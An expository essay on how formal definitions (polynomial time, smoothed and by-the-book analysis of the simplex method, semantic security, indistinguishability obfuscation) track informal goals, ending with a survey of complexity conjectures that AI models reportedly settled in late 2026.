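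Some corner of this shape is always a best plan. George Dantzig's method, from 1947, starts at a corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. Here it can start with no furniture, move to 20 armoires (profit 60), add 30 beds (profit 120) and stop, because every edge from there lowers the profit. Industrial problems have far more variables, but *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that in practice the number of moves grows only about linearly with the dimensions of the problem.

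In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty found shapes on which the method does terribly. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, describe a version with an adjustable number, which we can set to 1/4. In two dimensions, the task is to make x₂ as large as possible subject to

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁/4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/4.

This is a square with its right-hand side shortened. Its corners are (0, 0), (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and (0, 1), and the last is the best. An edge leads straight to it from (0, 0). But suppose the method always changes the lowest-numbered variable when several edges would lead to a better corner. From (0, 0), moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises x₂ to 1/4, which is an improvement, so the method goes to (1, 1/4), then to (1, 3/4), and only then to (0, 1).

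We can add a third variable with x₂/4 ≤ x₃ ≤ 1 − x₂/4 and maximize x₃. On the floor of the new shape, x₃ rises with x₂, so the method repeats the whole tour of four corners. It then moves up to the ceiling, where x₃ rises as x₂ falls, and does the tour backwards. The method visits all eight corners, and x₃ increases with every move, taking the values 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. Each further variable doubles the number of corners on the tour, so 60 variables and 120 inequalities give 2^60 corners. At a billion corners a second, the tour again takes 36 years. Researchers have since found similar examples for almost every major rule for choosing edges.

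Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programming in polynomial time. Cook used this to argue that simplex was an exception among *algorithms* but did not violate the thesis about *problems*. But Spielman and Teng point out in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2004) that the ellipsoid method has never been competitive with simplex in practice, so the definition ranks the two algorithms in the wrong order for someone choosing software. Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method of 1984 is both polynomial and practical, which supports Cook's thesis but doesn't explain why simplex is fast.

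### Repairing the criterion

An obvious fix is to measure average running time instead of the worst case. From the late 1970s, Karl Heinz Borgwardt, Stephen Smale and others proved that versions of the simplex method take polynomial time on average over various kinds of random linear programs. But nobody could show that these random programs resembled real ones, the same problem Karp had with random inputs. The mathematician Alan Edelman called it a mistake to link a random matrix psychologically with a "typical" one. Spielman and Teng add that even a very strong average-case result could not show that an algorithm does well in any particular small neighbourhood of inputs, and one company's problems might all lie in the same neighbourhood.

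Their own proposal, smoothed analysis, sits between the two. Write C(x) for the number of steps an algorithm takes on input x. The three measures are then:

- *worst-case complexity*: the maximum of C(x) over all inputs x of size n;
- *average-case complexity*: the expected value of C(x) when x comes from a chosen random distribution on inputs of size n;
- *smoothed complexity*: the maximum, over all x of size n, of the expected value of C(x + noise), where the noise is Gaussian (bell-curve) with standard deviation σ relative to the magnitude of x.

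In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the worst input they can find, and random noise then changes every number in it slightly. If the noise level σ is zero, this is worst-case analysis, and if σ is so large that the noise swamps the input, it becomes average-case analysis. In SciLogs' *What is smoothed analysis?*, Teng illustrates low smoothed complexity with the image of someone trying to build a bad example while wearing boxing gloves.

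An algorithm has *polynomial smoothed complexity* if its smoothed complexity is at most a polynomial in n and 1/σ. Spielman and Teng chose this threshold partly by checking which algorithms would meet it. They considered a stricter version, with log(1/σ) in place of 1/σ, but rejected it as too close to the old criterion, because any linear programming algorithm that met it could be converted into one that is polynomial in the worst case. They also noticed that the known bad examples for the simplex method remain bad under exponentially small noise, so the versions of simplex they apply to would fail the stricter test.

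They then proved that the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity when it chooses edges by a particular rule, called the "shadow-vertex" rule. The name comes from projecting the shape onto a plane to form a shadow, and the length of the method's path depends on how many corners the shadow has. Noise makes very flat corners unlikely. A polygon turns through 360 degrees in all, so if each corner turns by a reasonable angle, there can't be many of them. This is only the intuition, and the rigorous proof takes up most of a 79-page paper.

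The theorem was a success for the new definition, though the first bound was polynomial with enormous exponents. Bach and Huiberts give it as n^86 d^55 σ^-30, ignoring logarithms, for n constraints, d variables and noise of size σ. With ten constraints, the first factor alone is 10^86. Two decades of work lowered the bound, and Bach and Huiberts's own is proportional to σ^(-1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4). They also proved that no simplex method can have a much weaker dependence on σ.

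Even an optimal theorem about a criterion doesn't show that the criterion describes anything real. Bach and colleagues, including Huiberts, doubt that the one used in smoothed analysis does. In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, whereas Gaussian noise makes every entry non-zero. Spielman and Teng had suggested restricting the noise to the entries that are already non-zero, but Klee and Minty's example then stays exponential for the lowest-numbered-variable rule, even with noise of a constant size. Smoothed analysis also gives better guarantees when there is more noise, while solver manuals tell users to supply their data as precisely as possible. Real coefficients can also depend on each other. In one well-known test problem, independent random changes of 0.1% to the untidy-looking coefficients of a single constraint make the original solution violate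 it by 150% on average.

In their replacement, "by-the-book" analysis, researchers first find out how people build and use the algorithm, then choose assumptions to match, and only then prove theorems. The team read the source code of two open-source solvers and the manuals of two commercial ones, and talked to developers. They learned that every major solver deliberately adds small random changes to the problem's limits or costs before or during a run. They included these changes in their model, along with assumptions about scaling that they checked against standard test problems, and proved a polynomial bound on the expected number of moves without adding noise to the constraint matrix. The team acknowledges that the model is still a simplification. For instance, it assumes exact arithmetic, while the solvers they examined round numbers to a limited precision.

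The trick has looked more important since 24 November 2026, when OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. As stated in Kalai (2026), *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, the conjecture is that on any such shape the shortest route along edges between two corners is at most some polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and flat sides. A simplex method that only moves from exact corner to exact corner therefore can't be polynomial in the worst case, however cleverly it chooses its edges. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, concludes that changing the limits slightly now *provably* speeds the method up. The practical threat is small, since the smallest counterexample in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions by an AI model's estimate.

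### The prize problem and the question behind it

P versus NP inherits these mismatches because its definition uses polynomial time and the worst case. So, as Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, the formal problem and the informal question behind it could have different answers. There is now a precedent for both ways this could happen.

A proof that P = NP could be useless in practice, because the algorithm could be too slow to use. Something similar happened in late October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced within a day of each other that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation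 of ETH* shows that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number of more than 39,000 digits. Theorists lost a hypothesis on which they had based many results, but the new algorithms didn't help anyone with an actual formula to solve.

The other possibility is that P ≠ NP while, in Fortnow's words, SAT solvers and neural nets "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". The simplex method, for example, has been known since 1972 to be inefficient in the worst case, yet it is used daily. A proof of P ≠ NP would show that every fast algorithm for Clique fails on some network, but that network need not resemble Facebook. The formal problem has a success criterion, so the Clay Institute can judge a proof either way, but the informal question still lacks one because nobody has specified which problems "we actually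 care about".

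## Defining security against an adversary, and testing the definition

Edmonds and Cobham could check their definition against problems that people already agreed were easy or hopeless. Cryptographers had no such examples for secrecy, because a scheme has to withstand attackers whose methods nobody knows yet. Until the early 1980s, they designed schemes and waited for attacks. As Rogaway recalls in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it.

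In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, defined what secure encryption must achieve. They began with the informal goal that someone who knows the encryption method and sees the encrypted message "cannot obtain any information" about the original. To make this exact, they had to specify an *adversary* (any algorithm within stated resource limits that tries to break a guarantee), what information it receives, and what counts as success.

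### Hard to reverse is not the same as secret

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) raised two objections to the obvious definition of security, that nobody else can efficiently recover the message. First, a function might be hard to reverse on typical numbers but easy on the rare ones that encode English sentences. Second, even if nobody else can recover the whole message, part of it may be easy to find.

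A small example shows the second problem. Someone chooses a secret whole number x from 1 to 10 and publishes y, the remainder when 2^x is divided by 11. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that x is hard to recover when 11 is replaced by a suitable prime of several hundred digits. But anyone can tell whether x is even by dividing y^5 by 11, because the remainder is 1 exactly when x is even. If y = 3, then 3^5 = 243, which leaves remainder 1, so x is even (it is 8). If y = 7, then 7^5 = 16,807, which leaves remainder 10, so x is odd (it is 7). The same test works for a large prime p, with (p − 1)/2 as the power.

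Goldwasser and Micali cared about such leaks because they wanted people to be able to play poker over the telephone, and the game is ruined if a player can work out the colour of a hidden card. Lipton had already found that an earlier scheme for this leaked one bit about the hidden cards.

### Two ways to define "reveals nothing"

One of their two answers, *semantic security*, compares how well an adversary can guess facts about a message with and without the encrypted message (the ciphertext). Suppose a company's staff vote on a strike, and everybody knows that 70% will vote no. Let f be any fact about a message m, such as which way the person voted. In one game, somebody draws a vote at random and the adversary guesses f(m) without seeing anything. The adversary's best strategy is to guess "no" every time, which is right 70% of the time. In the other game, the adversary has the public key,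 chooses f, sees an encryption of m and then guesses f(m).

A scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary does noticeably better in the second game than the best blind guess does in the first. The adversary's gain must be *negligible*, meaning that for every fixed c, it falls below 1/k^c once the key length k is large enough. This must hold for every f, even one that no computer could evaluate, and for every way of drawing the messages.

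Later versions replace the blind guess with a second algorithm. Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* requires that for every efficient algorithm A that sees the ciphertext, there is an efficient algorithm B that does about as well without it. Both algorithms know the message's length and may have side information, such as an opinion poll of the staff, so the definition doesn't require encryption to hide what people already knew.

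Semantic security captures the intention well but is awkward to use, because a proof has to deal with every fact and every distribution of messages. Goldwasser and Micali's other definition, now usually called *indistinguishability*, needs only two messages:

1. A key generator produces a public key and a private key, and the adversary receives the public one.
2. The adversary picks two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁.
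3. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The adversary, who still has the public key and both messages, says which one the referee encrypted.

The adversary's *advantage* is the probability of answering "m₁" when the referee encrypted m₁, minus the probability of answering "m₁" when the referee encrypted m₀. An adversary who guesses at random has advantage 0 and wins half the time, while one who is always right has advantage 1. The chance of winning is 1/2 plus half the advantage. A scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has only negligible advantage. The encryptions of some pairs of messages may still be easy to tell apart, as long as no efficient adversary can find such a pair.

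Any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way fails this test. In plain RSA, for example, the sender raises the message to a published power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a published number n. With a toy key of n = 77 and power 7, if 2 stands for "yes" and 3 for "no", then "yes" becomes 51 and "no" becomes 31. An adversary who sees 51 can encrypt both words with the public key and check which result matches, without having to reverse the encryption. They win every time, even if n has a thousand digits.

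The remedy is to toss coins while encrypting, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the public key is a product n of two secret primes together with a suitable number y. To encrypt the bit 0, the sender picks a random x (sharing no factor with n) and sends the remainder of x² after division by n. To encrypt 1, the sender uses y·x² instead. With n = 77 = 7 × 11 and y = 6, two choices of x give these results:

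| Bit | Random x | Ciphertext | Remainder on dividing the ciphertext by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 23 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 73 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 61 | 5 |

The squares leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so the receiver, who knows that 7 is a factor of n, can read the bit. In 1801 Gauss discussed the problem of telling the two kinds of number apart without knowing the factors of n. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that no efficient algorithm solves this problem and proved that, if they were right, the scheme passes the test. The encrypted message is much longer than the original, because each bit becomes a number about as long as n.

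### Why the two definitions agree

One half of the equivalence, that semantic security implies indistinguishability, is easy to prove. If an adversary can tell encryptions of m₀ and m₁ apart, let the messages be just those two, each with probability 1/2, and let f be 0 for m₀ and 1 for m₁. A guess at f made without the ciphertext is right half the time, and the adversary does better, so the scheme isn't semantically secure.

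*GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gives a proof of the other half that fits on a page. Let p be the success rate of the best blind guess at f(m), and suppose some algorithm predicts f(m) from the ciphertext with probability p + ε. The adversary draws two messages m₀ and m₁ at random, and the referee encrypts one. The adversary then runs the algorithm on the ciphertext to get a prediction b. If b equals f of exactly one of the two messages, the adversary names that message. Otherwise, it tosses a coin to choose between them.

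Say the referee encrypted m₀. Then b equals f(m₀) with probability at least p + ε. The other message had no influence on the ciphertext, so b is only a blind guess about it and equals f(m₁) with probability at most p. Cases in which b matches both messages or neither end in a coin toss and favour nobody, so the chance of naming the right message is

1/2 + ½(Pr[b = f(m₀)] − Pr[b = f(m₁)]) ≥ 1/2 + ε/2.

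For example, an algorithm that predicts the strike votes correctly 80% of the time wins at least 55% of these games, averaged over pairs of messages. It must therefore win at least 55% of the time on some particular pair, so the scheme fails the indistinguishability test.

This proof is short partly because Dodis and Ruhl changed the definition. Their distinguisher must compare b with f(m₀) and f(m₁), so they allow only facts for which a fast program can check a proposed answer. They defend the restriction by asking what use a guess is to an adversary who can't tell whether it is right. Goldwasser and Micali's longer proof covers every f because it never evaluates f. It uses sampling to look for two messages and an answer that the algorithm gives noticeably more often for one than for the other.

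Lipton and Ken Regan thought that Goldwasser and Micali won the Turing Award mostly for this definition, though they added in *Psst—It's The Definition* that it "needed some work" afterwards. So in cryptography, at least, there has been a large exception to Bessis's rule that definitions are worth zero points.

### What to try before building on a definition

Rogaway stresses in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012) that people construct definitions rather than discover them. Nothing guarantees that a definition suits its purpose, but anyone can run some checks on it before spending years on theorems about it.

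A good first test of the definition is to look for something worthless that satisfies it. Suppose an encryption scheme turns every message into the number 0. Its ciphertexts reveal nothing, so every adversary has advantage exactly 0, and the scheme passes the game even though it destroys every message. The definition rules this scheme out only by also requiring that decrypting an encrypted message always gives the message back.

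Rogaway's example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that should look random. He first specifies only the type of object, such as a function from 100 bits to 200 bits. Even a function that always outputs 200 zeros qualifies, because he measures quality separately. The function does terribly on that measure, because an adversary who asks for one string and checks whether it is all zeros can tell the generator from true randomness with advantage 1 − 2^-200.

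A definition can also be so strict that nothing satisfies it. In 1949 Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy to mean that an adversary with unlimited time learns nothing about the message from the ciphertext. No public-key scheme can achieve this, because such an adversary could encrypt both candidate messages with every possible sequence of coin tosses until one matched the ciphertext. Similarly, an adversary who can try every seed can distinguish the output of any pseudorandom generator from random strings with advantage at least 1/2. Limiting the adversary to polynomial time leaves room for a scheme to satisfy the definition, and Goldwasser and Micali exhibited one that does so under a hardness assumption.

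Semantic security is defined by what a spy could learn, and indistinguishability by a guessing game. Andrew Yao proposed a third definition, and Micali, Charles Rackoff and Bob Sloan showed that all three are equivalent. It is reassuring when definitions that started from different intuitions agree, as when Cobham's description of polynomial time, which didn't mention machines, matched the machine-based one. But the agreement doesn't prove that the shared notion is the one people need, since all three definitions could leave out the same thing.

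Finally, a definition of security should hold under composition, so that secure parts combine into a secure whole. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts one bit at a time, so they had to show that hiding single bits is enough to hide long messages. Suppose an adversary answers "1" with a probability that differs by 0.3 between encryptions of 0000 and 1011. We can change the first message into the second one bit at a time, going from 0000 to 1000 to 1010 to 1011. The probability changes by 0.3 over these three steps, so at least one step changes it by 0.1 or more. The messages before and after that step differ in only one bit, and we can use the adversary to guess that bit. For a message of any polynomial length, the advantage shrinks only by a polynomial factor, so a noticeable advantage against the whole message gives a noticeable advantage against one bit.

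Composition can also go wrong where nobody thought a definition was necessary. Rogaway describes how cryptographers had separate definitions for keeping a message private and for proving that nobody had altered it. People who wanted both combined the two mechanisms, but some ways of combining them don't work. Nobody defined the combined goal, *authenticated encryption*, until around 2000. When the US National Security Agency later released its own scheme, Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and three other researchers broke it right away. He credits the definition, because an attacker who knows the exact rules of the game can look for strategies that follow them but still defeat the purpose.

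A definition that Rogaway published with Mihir Bellare in 1995 turned out to have a flaw. It covered protocols that give two computers a shared temporary key. The adversary had to distinguish the real key from a random one, and that test had to be its last move. Rackoff constructed an example that met the definition but was unsafe for some applications that later used the key. Allowing the adversary to continue after the test fixed the problem. Rogaway concludes that first attempts at complicated definitions usually contain poor choices or outright errors, and that a good definition survives the repairs.

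A definition can pass all these checks and still be of little use. Rogaway spent time on protocols that let Alice learn that Bob was present a moment ago, and came to think this goal was nearly pointless because Bob may have left since. He judges a definition mainly by how many people use it and whether they say interesting things with it. That is sensible, but researchers have to decide whether to work on a definition before they have the most important evidence about it.

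### Obfuscation: from an impossible definition to a possible one

Program obfuscation went through nearly all of this in twenty years. The aim is a compiler that turns a program into an equivalent one that nobody can understand. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested scrambling an encryption program that contains a secret key and publishing the result as a public key. A company could also use obfuscation to sell software that relies on a secret method without revealing the method.

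*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; the full version of a paper first presented in 2001) examines the natural definition, that an obfuscated program should be a *virtual black box*. This means that whatever anyone can efficiently compute from the program's text, they could also compute just by running it on inputs of their choice.

Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet, because anybody who holds the obfuscated program can output a working copy of it, while somebody who can only run the program often can't. So Barak and colleagues weakened the requirement as far as they could, by considering only adversaries that output a single bit. For every efficient adversary A that reads the obfuscated program, there must be an efficient simulator S that can only run the program, and whose probability of outputting 1 differs from A's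 by a negligible amount. They then proved that no obfuscator can meet even this weaker requirement for every program.

The proof is easiest to follow with two programs, C and D, built from two random k-bit strings, α and β. Program C outputs β when given α, and k zeros when given anything else. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

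Someone with obfuscated copies of both C and D can feed the text of C into D. Obfuscation doesn't change what programs do, so D always outputs 1. If C is replaced with a program Z that outputs k zeros on every input, D outputs 0, except in the one case in 2^k where β is all zeros. The person can therefore tell from a single bit whether they hold C or Z.

A simulator that can only run C and D has to guess α to get anything but zeros out of C, and has to write a program that outputs β when given α to get a 1 out of D. If k is 100, each attempt has about one chance in 2^100 of succeeding, so the simulator can't distinguish C from Z. The argument doesn't depend on how the obfuscator works. It uses only the fact that a program, however scrambled, is a short text that another program can take as input, which black-box access doesn't provide.

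To get the result for one program, Barak and colleagues combined C and D, adding an input bit that selects which of the two runs. The adversary feeds one half of the program to the other. For circuits, which accept inputs of only one fixed size, the scrambled program may be too big to fit into its own input. Getting around this requires one-way functions. But efficient obfuscators would imply that one-way functions exist, so the proof that such obfuscators are impossible needs no unproved assumption.

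To answer the objection that nobody would want to obfuscate such a contrived program, the paper also constructs encryption and signature schemes that meet the usual definitions of security, but whose secret key anyone can extract from any program that encrypts or signs with it. Diffie and Hellman's idea therefore can't work for every secure scheme, though it could still work for particular ones.

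In the same paper, the team proposed a weaker definition. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* must scramble programs so that, for any two of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient adversary can tell which one it started from. For example, (x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy are two ways of calculating the same thing. If someone pads them to equal length and obfuscates one, an efficient adversary shouldn't be able to tell which it was.

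This definition avoids the impossibility proof because it guarantees nothing about programs that compute different functions, as C and Z do. One very slow method meets every requirement except efficiency. It replaces each program with the first one in dictionary order that has the same length and does the same job. The guarantee is weak, though, because the obfuscated version may display a secret if every program for the task has to display it. Barak and colleagues called the definition's usefulness limited and had only "very slight" hope that anyone could satisfy the definition efficiently.

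They did prove one encouraging result, that an indistinguishability obfuscator is in one sense as good as any obfuscator that exists. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose somebody has a better obfuscator, B, and we apply B to a program and then the indistinguishability obfuscator to the result. B's output does the same job as the original program, so once we pad the original to the same size, the indistinguishability obfuscator must make the two look alike. Obfuscating the padded original therefore reveals no more than B's output would. Still, nobody can say in advance what the indistinguishability obfuscator will hide in a given case.

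The first serious candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation came in 2013. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) reports that most later constructions either had no simple assumption behind them or relied on one invented for the purpose, and that many went through cycles of attack and repair. Programmers working without proofs did no better. Attackers broke all 97 obfuscated programs entered in a 2021 contest before it ended.

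Meanwhile, researchers used the definition without a trustworthy construction. In a talk, Sahai counted more than 100 papers on what indistinguishability obfuscation would make possible. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) then built it from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons, and they later reduced the number to three. The first is that a certain problem on elliptic curves is hard. The second is that random linear equations are hard to solve when a few of the answers contain errors. The third is that a pseudorandom generator exists whose output bits each depend on only a fixed number of input bits.

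Well-studied assumptions can still fail, and a large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve one. The 2022 survey also lists practical efficiency as an open problem. But the construction answered a question open since 2001, whether anything could meet the definition under assumptions that cryptographers already accepted. It is also a reason for caution for anyone who hopes to learn what a neural network does by reading it.

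The checks were useful for the first definition, because asking whether it excludes everything led to a proof that it does. They were a poor guide to the second. In 2001 it looked weak, and the researchers who proposed it doubted that anyone could meet it and that it would be much use. A plausible candidate appeared after twelve years and a good one after nineteen. A committee that funded definitions by expected usefulness would probably have rejected this one.

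### What the proof leaves out

Goldwasser and Micali's adversary only listens. Suppose it can also change messages in transit, and the messages are votes, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In the toy scheme above, 23 is an encryption of "no". The adversary multiplies 23 by the public number y = 6 and takes the remainder after dividing by 77. The result, 61, is an encryption of "yes". The adversary has reversed the vote without learning what it was, and the same attack works for keys of any length. The theorem is still correct, because it is about what adversaries can learn. Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that eavesdropping isn't the only kind of attack, and later definitions give the adversary more power.

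The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have made the best-known case that this kind of gap is a general problem. *Another look at "provable security"* (2007) examines several typical results. In some cases they found the formal treatment consistent with common sense, but in others they thought informal arguments were enough to reject its conclusions. In their view, the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is "often of limited relevance" to security and frequently leads to misleading papers. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, an overview of fifteen years of their critiques, puts side channels under the heading of inadequate definitions. A side channel is information that leaks from the physical machine, such as how long it takes to decrypt a message. A definition that mentions only ciphertexts doesn't cover an adversary who can measure that time.

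Some theorists replied angrily to Koblitz and Menezes, saying their critique had less insight than post-modernism. They also objected that the two were attacking the whole method of giving clear definitions and then reasoning carefully, and doing so under a slogan that the method's founders hadn't coined.

Rogaway conceded in his 2004 paper that every definition contains a model and that every model is partly false, because real computers take time, use power and give off radiation, and the standard definitions ignore all three. He still thought definitions had made cryptography a science. The NSA's scheme supports him, since a definition helped people find the flaw quickly. The critics establish a narrower point than their tone suggests, but it matters to anyone who relies on a proof, because "provably secure" means little to a user who doesn't know what the adversary was allowed to do.

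WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s, shows that a gap can survive even careful work. When a laptop joins a network, it and the access point exchange a few messages, called a handshake, to set up a fresh secret key. Researchers had proved that the handshake keeps this key secret. In 2017 others published an attack in which the attacker never learns the key. The attacker replays a handshake message, which makes the laptop reinstall the same key and reset the counter it uses to encrypt each packet of data. The laptop then encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used, which can expose their contents.

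The handshake proof covered the secrecy of the key but did not model when a device should install it. Security proofs for this kind of encryption, including those built on Rogaway's definition of authenticated encryption, assume that the counter value never repeats. Each part was secure by its own definition, but the attack exploited the way the two interacted. Checking the proofs by machine wouldn't have helped, because a checker tests whether a proof establishes its formal statement, not whether that statement covers what the users of a network need. Manufacturers fixed the flaw with software updates that stop a device from reinstalling a key it already uses, and neither proof needed correction.

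## Handing a precise problem to strangers and machines: the fate of complexity theory's conjectures

The three researchers who broke the NSA's encryption scheme alongside Rogaway didn't need to ask him what counted as a break. Similarly, once a theorist has published a precise conjecture, people in other fields and machines can try to settle it without consulting the theorist. In the eight weeks after 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, AI systems settled several of complexity theory's best-known questions.

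| Question | Posed | Settled | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the best exponent for multiplying matrices? | 1969 | November 2026 | 2.25, for arithmetic circuits |
| Does P equal NP? | 1971 | open | |
| Is the permanent as easy as the determinant (VP versus VNP)? | 1979 | November 2026 | no |
| Does 3-SAT need exponential time? | 1999 | October 2026 | no |
| Is the unique games conjecture true? | 2002 | October 2026 | yes |
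| Is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture true? | about 2008 | November 2026 | yes |

### The permanent and the determinant

Suppose Ann can do jobs 1 and 2, Bob can do jobs 1, 2 and 3, and Cem can do jobs 2 and 3. We can record this in a 3 × 3 matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1). To compute the *permanent* of a matrix, we pick one entry from each row so that no two picks share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for all possible picks. Here, each product is 1 if the picks give everybody a different job they can do, and 0 otherwise, so the permanent counts the ways to do this and equals 3. The *determinant* adds up the same products with a minus sign in front of half of them, and here it equals −1.

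Those minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. The formula for a 20 × 20 matrix adds and subtracts about 2.4 × 10^18 products. However, subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so we can turn many of the entries into zeros and finish with fewer than 3,000 multiplications and divisions. This shortcut doesn't work for the permanent, which can change when we subtract rows. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent, even of a matrix of zeros and ones, is as hard as counting the certificates for any NP problem.

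Valiant also suggested comparing the two on a simpler kind of computer, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An *algebraic circuit* starts from variables and constants and can only add and multiply, though it can reuse earlier results. *VP* is the class of polynomials, with reasonable degree and number of variables, that circuits of polynomial size can compute. The determinant is in VP. To get a polynomial in *VNP*, we take one from VP, substitute every combination of zeros and ones for some of its variables, and add up the results. This is like NP, except that we add over all certificates instead of checking whether any of them passes. The permanent is complete for VNP, so if it were in VP, the two classes would be equal.

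Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November 2026 that they are different. Anthropic's proof shows that circuits for the permanent of an n × n matrix need size at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω hides a constant factor. Since n^c equals 2^(c log n), the bound is n raised to a power that grows like (log n)^(1/3), so it eventually exceeds every polynomial, but only slowly. If the hidden constant is 1, the power reaches 10 only when n is 2^1000.

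Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had started a long research program to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry and representation theory. Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. It splits into two cases and handles one by diagonalisation, the style of argument Turing used. Valiant didn't specify a method when he posed the question, so nobody had to accept the program's approach to answer it.

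The result doesn't settle P versus NP, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers. Fortnow illustrates this with two tasks. Deciding whether any input makes a simple logical circuit output "true" is NP-complete, but randomness makes it easy to decide whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes anything other than zero. If a polynomial of degree d isn't zero everywhere, and we choose each variable at random from 1 to 100d, the result is zero at most 1% of the time. A few tries will therefore almost certainly reveal a non-zero polynomial.

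### One premise proved and another refuted

Theorists had used the unique games conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis as premises for many other results. In October 2026, machines proved the conjecture and, three weeks later, refuted the hypothesis.

Subhash Khot proposed the unique games conjecture in 2002. It concerns long lists of equations such as x − y = 3, where every variable takes a value from 0 to 9 and we keep only the last digit of each difference. Each value of x allows only one value of y, which is why the problem is called "unique". If some assignment satisfies all the equations, we can easily find it by trying each of the ten values for one variable and following the equations from there to the others. But if the best assignment satisfies only 99% of them, following one of the remaining 1% gives wrong values for every variable we work out from it.

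Khot conjectured that, for any small ε, if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish a system in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from one in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ε. If the conjecture is true, then for ε = 1%, an efficient algorithm that could distinguish systems where 99% of the constraints can be satisfied from those where at most 1% can be would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP.

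Khot's Unique Games Conjecture had consequences for problems that look quite different. Suppose we want to divide a network of people into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Khot and three colleagues had shown that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better percentage if the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP. The October release included a Lean proof of the conjecture, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), so this limit now depends only on P ≠ NP.

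In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, n. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√(log n)) steps. The factor multiplying n in the exponent, 1/√(log n), shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But it shrinks very slowly, and halving it requires raising the number of variables to the fourth power.

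The algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic count satisfying assignments, though the refutation only requires deciding whether one exists. They still don't help with real formulas, and Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version would ever beat the search technique used in today's SAT solvers.

Experts had studied both premises for decades, and both were precise enough for others to build on, but no one could have determined from either fact which of the two was true.

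### A quantum question without the quantum mechanics

A quantum algorithm can sometimes determine a property of a long string of bits with exponentially fewer queries than any classical algorithm needs. The known examples rely on special strings, such as ones that encode a repeating pattern. Aaronson describes in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* how he tried from about 1999 to find out whether such speedups are possible on most strings. Around 2008 he noticed that a statement about polynomials, if true, would rule them out.

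If a quantum algorithm looks at the string T times, its probability of answering YES is a polynomial p of degree at most 2T in the bits. Let the *variance* of p be the average difference between its values on two random strings, and let the *influence* of a bit be the average change in p when we flip that bit. The conjecture is that for any polynomial of degree d whose values on strings of bits stay between 0 and 1, some bit has a noticeable influence, at least polynomial in variance/d.

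An ordinary algorithm can then simulate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into p, and repeats. On most strings, what remains of p is nearly constant after a number of reads polynomial in T, and the algorithm outputs that constant.

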